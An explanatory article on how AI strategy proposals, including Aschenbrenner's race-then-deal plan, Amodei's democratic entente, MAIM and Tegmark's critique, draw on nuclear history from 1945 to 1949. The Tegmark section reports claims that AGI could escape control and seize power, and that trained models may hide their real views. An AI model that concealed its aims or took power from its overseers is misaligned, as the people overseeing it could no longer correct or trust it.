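# The atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 in strategies for a Western lead in AI

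## The American atomic monopoly and the AI strategies that cite it

The American atomic monopoly was the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. It lasted from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. During this period, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, offered the United Nations a plan for international control of atomic energy, and supplied West Berlin by air through a Soviet blockade.

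Since 2024, several writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have looked for guidance in the atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 and the nuclear diplomacy that followed. They expect AI to become a source of military power comparable to the atomic bomb, and they ask what the leading country should do. Some want a coalition of democracies to develop it first and bargain with other countries from that position. Others think rivals would sabotage the attempt. A third group wants to try international control of AI, although the attempt to control atomic energy this way failed in 1946. The camps cite different episodes of nuclear history, from different decades.

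### From Trinity to the Soviet test

The people behind the American bomb expected their monopoly to be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, made a nearly correct estimate in September 1944, before any working bomb existed. They put the American and British lead at three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

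The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, was in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Until then nobody could be sure that the weapon would work, and estimates of its power varied widely, as the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* recounts. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within a week. On 15 November President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep atomic weapons to itself, although only the United States had them at the time. Truman reasoned that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up in time, as he recalled in a 1949 statement now at the Truman Library.

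The problem of control then went to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented the American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban the weapons first and settle enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946 (some accounts give 30 December). By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union continued working on a bomb throughout the negotiations.

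On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes from the western zones of Germany into West Berlin. American and British aircraft began flying in supplies two days later, and the blockade lasted until 12 May 1949, according to Gammon's *The Berlin Airlift*. The entire blockade, nearly eleven months, took place during the American atomic monopoly. The flights continued until 30 September to build up a reserve. The airlift delivered more than 2.3 million tons of cargo in total, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1949 – The Berlin Airlift*.

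The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, while the Berlin airlift was still running, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government did not announce the test. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents for the National Security Archive, recounts that an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris on its filters on 3 September. Scientists spent most of the next three weeks identifying the debris, and Truman told the public on 23 September. American analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

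Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States therefore lost its monopoly in 1949 but kept its superiority for years afterwards. AI writers who use the period do not always make this distinction.

### Leads, advantages and threats

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include scientific research, and this is the main reason strategists care: a system of that kind could design new weapons, and could also design better AI. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)

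A lead is the time a rival would need to reach what the leader can do today, and people easily confuse it with the size of the gap in capability. The American lead of July 1945 was four years and six weeks, though nobody could have known the figure until the Soviet test. How much a month of lead matters depends on how fast the technology is moving, so writers who expect very rapid progress consider even short leads very important. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, for example, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

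In this literature, settling the matter means having a decisive advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose terms on every rival. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described such an advantage in a June 2026 essay, writing that a country three years behind in AI could find itself in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. A monopoly does not necessarily give its holder such an advantage. In June 1948 the United States owned every atomic bomb in the world, and the Soviet Union closed the roads to Berlin anyway. It is harder to determine whether the bomb kept the crisis from going further.

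Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. The strategist Bernard Brodie saw early that the bomb would push armed forces toward deterrence. The military had existed to win wars, he wrote in 1946, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point). The best-known form of deterrence is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD requires two nuclear powers and weapons that can survive a surprise attack. Neither requirement was met in 1948, and the Soviet Union's handful of bombs in 1951 still did not meet the second.

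Nuclear forces survive largely by hiding, above all in submarines, and AI could change the nuclear balance by making them easier to find. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade at that rate would yield a century's worth of progress, while navies plan for their submarines to serve for decades. The Modern War Institute article presents this as less alarming, because AI would also help the side that hides, with better decoys and drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

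Preventive action is force or sabotage used to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. An American raid on Soviet atomic laboratories in 1947 would have been preventive. So would a cyberattack today on a data centre where a rival was training a superintelligence. Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for a strike against an imminent attack, but usage in the AI debate is loose. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article presenting the sabotage argument to a general audience, uses "preemptive" for plainly preventive action.

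### The nuclear comparison in AI policy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) mentions electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and "at least fifty other things" to which AI has been compared, and concludes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended, in its 2024 report, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Pruet and colleagues make a more cautious comparison. They think the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when a range of new technologies, including the bomb, forced governments to rethink security over decades.

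Most references to the atomic monopoly in AI strategies are rhetorical, and a mistake about some detail of 1946 would not undermine them. A few proposals depend much more on the history, because they offer a particular episode as evidence that a particular course of action works.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to build a lead of about two years and, once it is clear they will win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. Aschenbrenner's precedent is "the path we took with nukes," in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons.

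Amodei's version is the entente, a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain a military advantage and shares the benefits with states that support it. He described it in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and compared the sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. (The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the passage.) The June 2026 essay keeps the coalition and adds detail on how members would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

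Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to challenge any such lead in AI. They describe a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any state from seeking AI dominance. They model it on the way mutual assured destruction replaced the American atomic monopoly, and they also cite sabotage of nuclear programmes.

Proposals for shared control of AI come from more than one source. Gibbons notes that people looking for ways to govern AI have studied the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory named after the European physics centre. The Baruch Plan is an obvious precedent for such a laboratory.

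| Strategy | Proposed by | Nuclear episode behind it | Date of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win first, then offer a deal | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Peaceful technology in exchange for nonproliferation | Treaty of 1968 |
| Entente of democracies | Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Atoms for Peace | From 1953 |
| MAIM | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Monopoly giving way to MAD; the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges | 1949 to the 1960s; about 2010 |
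| Shared control | Various | Baruch Plan; International Atomic Energy Agency | 1946; 1957 |

Atoms for Peace and the Nonproliferation Treaty both came after the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the AI strategies that cite them are about what a country can do while it is decisively ahead.

### How to judge a precedent

Anyone can check a claim that a strategy has worked before, whereas "AI is like the bomb" is too loose to be true or false. Checking whether a strategy has worked before involves stating the claim exactly, identifying the feature of the historical case that it depends on, and finding out whether the case had that feature.

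Critics of the nuclear comparison mostly ask whether AI resembles the bomb, rather than whether the comparison gets the history right. The resemblance has to be addressed eventually, but judging it involves forecasts about machines that nobody has built. Claims about 1945–1949 can be checked against the historical record now, and any that fail can be rejected without waiting for those forecasts.

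A great power can tell that its rival has crossed a critical line, as the United States did in 1949, only if the crossing is visible. Filters on a US plane picked up debris from the Soviet test within days, although the surveillance network had been running routinely only since that spring and, by Burr's account, its previous 111 alerts had all come from natural events such as earthquakes. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior officials still did not want to believe the result, and the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any comparable trace.

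The filters, though, caught debris from a finished bomb. The project that produced it had stayed hidden well enough for analysts to be wrong by almost four years. The 1949 detection is therefore a fair precedent for a government that only wants to learn that its monopoly is over, but it is close to a counterexample for one that hopes to step in before the rival succeeds. Readers can't really check a claim based on the episode until whoever cites it says which of these aims they mean.

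AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison partly because a nuclear weapon has binary value (a state has one or it does not), while the value of AI is continuous. The binary description is doubtful for arsenals around 1950, when the Soviet Union had few usable bombs. It fits the politics better, because the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, seems to have changed what both governments were prepared to do well before it much changed the military balance. The test helped prompt NSC 68, an American government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending, and Burr writes that it emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South.

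Even if the precedent is sound, the atomic monopoly is only one case. One case can show that an outcome is possible or disprove a claim that something always happens, but it provides very little evidence about odds. Surviving the Cold War also doesn't prove that the strategy was good. Aschenbrenner thinks survival took too much luck, and Pruet and colleagues, who want to rely on luck far less next time, say much the same.

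For strategies built around an AI lead, the features worth checking come down to six questions.

- Does the lead last? A country that plans to win first and negotiate afterwards needs time for both. Spies took some of that time from the United States: stolen information saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two, in Burr's estimate.
- What can it compel? Being ahead and being obeyed are different things, and the years 1945 to 1949 contain several occasions on which to compare them.
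- Will the rival accept the offer? Terms that look generous to the leader may look like a trap from the other side. The reception of the Baruch Plan is the obvious test.
- Is there a precedent for the resulting regime? If a strategy ends in a nonproliferation agreement, it matters who signed the original one, and how the balance of power stood at the time.
- Who holds the lead? The Manhattan Project belonged to a government, and its scientists worked in isolation. Private companies build today's most advanced AI, and some of them release models that anyone can download.
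- What if the rival will not wait? Stalin answered the American monopoly by building a bomb. A government that expected to fall behind for good, with no chance of catching up later, might attack the leader's project instead.

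## Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives the fullest version of the idea that the United States should win the race to superintelligence and negotiate afterwards. He self-published the 165-page essay series in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him from a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Before the series came out, he had few readers outside AI safety circles, according to Fortune (2025). He now runs an investment fund that stands to gain if his forecasts are right.

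His argument about China runs through several chapters, and he doesn't lay it out premise by premise. Put in order, the premises behind the strategy are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence will give its holder a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and large enough to disarm a rival that has nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete for it, and a dictatorship that won could make its rule permanent.
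3. No treaty can stop the race while the two sides are nearly level, because either could break the treaty and win.
4. A coalition of democracies with a lead of about two years would have time to make the technology safe. With a lead of two months it would not.
5. Once China sees that it is going to lose, it will accept a deal. It gets noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return it joins a nonproliferation regime.
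6. The United States has already done something like this with nuclear weapons.

### What a lead is worth in war

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. By the figures he gives, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions and better sensors.

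Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligent systems doing the research could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would equal only about twenty months of ordinary progress, so his claim that a few months could be decisive depends on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research. During that period, AI might advance from roughly human-level to far superhuman systems, whose hacking alone could shut down a less advanced military.

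Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the Gulf War provides little evidence about disarming a nuclear power. *Situational Awareness* offers only forecasts about that. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Together, these would have to work almost perfectly, since one surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. The outcome also depends on how hard the leader is willing to fight. The United States had a far greater technological lead over the Taliban than over Iraq, but it left Afghanistan in 2021.

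### Why he rejects a treaty first

Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to expect the United States and China to agree instead on limits before either has superintelligence. He reasons that a government taking superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement by suddenly racing, secretly or openly, for the capability it had promised not to pursue, and would suspect the other of planning to do the same.

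In a footnote he explains why some arms control escapes this problem. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. In an invented example, suppose both sides keep 5,000 and one secretly builds 200 more. Each can still destroy the other, so the cheater gains nothing. If both had disarmed to zero, the same 200 warheads would be a monopoly. Fast-changing technology creates a similar danger, he adds, citing the naval limits that followed the First World War. An AI treaty would face both difficulties, because neither side would have any superintelligence and the technology would be changing very fast.

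This is probably his best use of nuclear history, because it is based on how arsenals work and would hold even if he were wrong about any particular negotiation. But it assumes that a side that cheats can make a lot of progress before anyone notices. If the other side saw the first ten warheads being assembled, it would have time to respond, and the treaty might hold even with arsenals at zero. So the argument depends largely on whether outsiders could detect a superintelligence project in time.

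### The two-year lead and the offer

Aschenbrenner wants the lead largely for safety. He imagines the leading country stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it can control its systems. A country two years ahead could do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but one only two months ahead would finish the pause four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause.

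In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could erase the American lead by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American algorithmic secrets might help China as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he considered the labs' security so poor that China could take them easily. His worst case was the theft of a finished model capable of doing AI research, which would end the lead at once.

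The offer to China comes once China's defeat is clear but, presumably, before the leader has finished turning its lead into weapons. In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on government control, Aschenbrenner extends the offer to a wider group of countries, including non-democracies. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses. The United States would share the benefits and promise not to use superintelligence to attack them.

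China would have to take that promise on trust. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the leader would soon be able to destroy China's nuclear forces with hardly any casualties, and nobody could make it keep the promise. He distrusts a treaty between equals because either side might break it, but a treaty offered after one side has won could still be broken by the winner. The closest he comes to an answer is the hope that allies in the coalition would restrain the United States.

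### His nuclear precedents

Aschenbrenner calls the American approach to nuclear weapons "the only path that's been shown to work". He draws on several episodes, which support different parts of the plan.

| Precedent | What he takes from it |
|---|---|
| Fermi's unpublished graphite measurements, 1940 | Secrecy can decide a race |
| The slow start of the American bomb project, 1939–1941 | Governments react late, then all at once |
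| The Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Allies can pool their work on a weapon |
| Government custody of nuclear weapons | Private companies should not command a decisive weapon |
| Atoms for Peace, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Sharing peaceful technology can buy restraint |
| Arms control in the 1980s | Limits are stable when both sides keep large arsenals |

Aschenbrenner recounts how, in the autumn of 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out. The Germans had no published figure to correct his error, so they pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner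 thinks this doomed their project. The story is a good argument for secrecy, but the same American programme later leaked badly to the Soviet Union.

The early history of the bomb project supports Aschenbrenner's forecast that the US government will be late to recognize the importance of AI. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government set up a committee, and Fermi waited months for $6,000. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

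None of these precedents covers what the United States got from the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when the Americans had the kind of lead Aschenbrenner wants.

### The official version

In 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal to Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote the recommendation as a sign that the idea of racing was gaining influence. They also thought most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

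The quoted sentence covers only the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, the race, and leaves out the offer to the loser. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure such a programme, treats the recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essay as part of the same growing call for government involvement. Its assessment of security is as bleak as his. It concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

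### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should not want a race.

If an American project could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. It might try a cyberattack, or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

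- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but in that case it isn't racing and the United States has no need to.
- The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely to work for something that needs enormous data centres.
- China might hold back because it expects to win. That requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. The two-year lead is supposed to make superintelligence safe, but China has less reason to wait as the lead grows.

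Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. An AI system would outclass every military and rival AI only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave engineers less time to learn how to control it. Whoever did control such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so winning could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two values in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 +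 *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. They therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, a side should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it rises to 11, victory is worth more than mutual restraint, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that victory by a coalition of democracies would be worth that much. Katzke and Futerman would answer that its value has to be discounted for war, loss of control and tyranny at home. Their real disagreement with him seems to be over how dangerous it is to win, which the game can't settle.

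One of their own examples favours racing. Suppose the United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Racing carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and restraint a 20 percent risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival would race. But the example leaves out war. The two options would be equally risky if racing added a ten-point risk of a Chinese attack, or if inspections halved the chance that China builds a superintelligence.

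It is uncertain whether inspections could be that good. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites and other intelligence to spot the data centres that a superintelligence project would need. But Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which satellites can't see. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would get harder if algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required, or if developers could spread the training over many sites.

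### Sabotage by the loser

Aschenbrenner proposes the offer partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. He writes that the incentives to strike first will be tremendous, because rivals will have only a limited time to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader pulls away for good. He also wants the government to defend data centres against outright attack.

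The offer is therefore hard to time. If it comes early, China may still hope to win, and the breakout problem applies. Once China is sure it will lose, it has its strongest motive to attack and may still have the means. The plan works only if at some point China has given up on winning but would rather sign than attack. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will see negotiating as its only option, but sabotage, which he himself warns about, is another.

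### The securitisation critique

Another criticism draws on securitisation theory in international relations. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats facing all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole. He found that attempts to deal with them tended to fail when the great powers saw the issue as a contest for national survival, as they did with the international control of atomic energy.

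Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He says the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone likes it. His critics reply that an influential forecast helps bring about what it predicts. By one count, he uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times.

Aschenbrenner's plan requires officials who were alarmed enough to build a lead to become calm enough to give some of it up. The critics' more damaging point is that a government that believes defeat means destruction will find it hard to stop for six months, however far ahead it is. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

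The best reply to the critics is that some threats are real whatever anyone calls them. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, generals would realize this even if nobody wrote about it. Two years of alarming language had also done less than the critics feared, at least judged by Aschenbrenner's own predictions.

### His political forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner dated his political forecasts, so readers can check them. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Commission raised that question sooner, in its November 2024 report. A year later the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which put the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on AI for science, and invoked the Manhattan Project in describing it.

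His larger forecasts had not come true by May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog. He had predicted that the leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge, that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that the democracies would form a coalition. Federal involvement has grown through contracts and voluntary commitments, but in late 2026 the leading labs were still separate, competing companies. He expected the government project itself by 2027 or 2028, so that forecast could still come true. The scorecard rates his technical predictions much higher, including the one that electricity would limit the building of data centres.

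Aschenbrenner had praised the export controls on chips and warned against building AI clusters in dictatorships, but US policy then moved in the other direction. In May 2025 the administration scrapped a rule limiting the worldwide export of AI chips. That November it approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Aschenbrenner had argued that China could manage with older chips and that stolen algorithms were the greater danger, so the sales alone don't defeat his plan, but they do suggest that the government values the lead less than his plan requires.

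## Amodei's entente of democracies

Dario Amodei's strategy depends even more than Aschenbrenner's on withholding chips from China. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. Amodei thinks the technology naturally favours those things, but he sees no strong reason to think it favours democracy or peace. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it is especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

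Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### The mechanism in 2024

The entente takes up little more than a paragraph of the essay. Amodei calls it his "current guess", and a footnote credits the name and the rough outline to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It works like this:

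1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which means building larger and more capable AI systems as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses the resulting advantage in AI to gain "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
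6. As more of the world joins, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads when it collapsed, 42 years after it ended the American atomic monopoly. Its collapse is therefore poor evidence that a rival will settle with a stronger opponent.

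The idea was already circulating among American security experts. Two months after the essay, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. Its co-authors included RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* the following year.

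### Export controls as a tool of strategy

Export controls legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to rival states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls blocking these sales to China perhaps the most important single action available. He considers chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it, so the supply also limits how many copies, or "geniuses", a country can have. A rival that stole a finished model but had a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies.

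His case also depends on timing. Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales spread American technology worldwide and help America "win". He compares this argument to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also doesn't think sales would make China dependent on American chips, because China is determined to build its own industry regardless.

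In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to gain its lead partly by moving fast. By January 2026 he also wanted to deny chips to autocracies so that democracies could move a little more slowly. If autocracies fall further behind, democracies gain a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. For example, if the coalition is one year ahead and export controls delay China by another two, the coalition could spend eighteen months on safety and still finish eighteen months ahead. In a footnote, Amodei says the delay would last a few years at most, since China will eventually make its own chips.

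Amodei has defended the controls' record in a separate essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the controls leave Chinese companies other ways to catch up. In July 2026, Anthropic itself complained that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

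### The coalition in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* is a much darker essay. Amodei's main political fear in it is an autocracy that nobody can overthrow. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Armed drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, and democratic intelligence services that use AI to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside.

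He also worries that democracies could abuse AI, and ranks them second only to the Chinese Communist Party among possible abusers. He argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

Five months later, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, turned this rule into a condition of membership. Countries in the coalition would:

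- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on AI's risks, including biological weapons and loss of control;
- spread the economic benefits, for example by approving AI-designed drugs under common rules;
- defend one another with AI, including drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it;
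- help one another through any employment crisis that AI causes.

The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If that proves impossible, he expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain repressive.

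In 2024, countries had to support a strategy to promote democracy in order to join, whereas the 2026 standards concern how a government uses AI. A mild autocracy might be able to meet them without holding an election, while the United States might not qualify. The safeguards Amodei has in mind include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data, both of which he proposed as changes to American practice. He names no body that would judge whether a country had met the standards.

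To explain how a three-year gap in AI could make a war as one-sided as Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, making drones, and so on.

Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen is hard to reconcile with his own forecasts. He expects AI to fit about a century of scientific progress into a decade. At that rate, a three-year lead would equal about thirty years of progress, which is much closer to the gap in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example than to the roughly five centuries between Marines and swordsmen.

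Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI could defeat a nuclear power. He thinks it might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches, and he considers it too risky for democracies to assume it can't. Chinese planners could reason the same way about the coalition's AI.

### Differences from the plan to win first

| | Win first, then offer a deal | Entente of democracies |
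|---|---|---|
| Timing of the offer | Once China's defeat is clear | While the coalition is building its lead |
| Main recipients | China and other adversaries | Democracies, then other third states, and adversaries last |
| What a country gives up | Its own superintelligence project | Competition with democracies (2024); AI-powered repression (2026) |
| What it receives | Noninterference and a share of the benefits | A share of the benefits, plus chips and mutual defence (2026) |
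| Intended result | A nonproliferation regime | A coalition that keeps growing |

Amodei's coalition can recruit other countries before China gives up. They can join at any time and benefit immediately, and each can see whether the coalition has kept its promises to earlier members.

However, the coalition has to be the only source of what it offers. In 2025, Washington approved chip sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia without requiring either country to join such a coalition. Countries that can buy chips this way have little reason to accept new limits on surveillance to get them.

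China's position would not be much better than under Aschenbrenner's plan. For years, China would watch the coalition grow and its own access to chips shrink, and Katzke and Futerman's warning about a Chinese attack would apply throughout.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied to Amodei within the month. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) focuses on the words "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI. He writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this one a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either builds AGI.

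He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to win. AGI will then arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and it will take power from whoever built it. The result would be an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, rather than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

Most of the argument rests on the claim that AGI will arrive before people know how to control it. Tegmark points out that forecasts for AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while controlling it had proved harder than many researchers expected. Companies had trained their models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expected the first AGI to combine language models with other software, such as databases and long-term memory, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

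Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own protection, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Developers could not proceed with AGI until they could quantify its risk, as builders of nuclear reactors must do for a meltdown. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, then press other countries to follow.

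This plan has the advantage of needing no treaty at the start, but it works only if both governments already agree with Tegmark about the danger. A government that thought it could control AGI would see its rival's caution as a chance to get ahead. The plan would also do little about Amodei's fear of permanent dictatorship, since a surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants already counts as under control.

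### The countries outside

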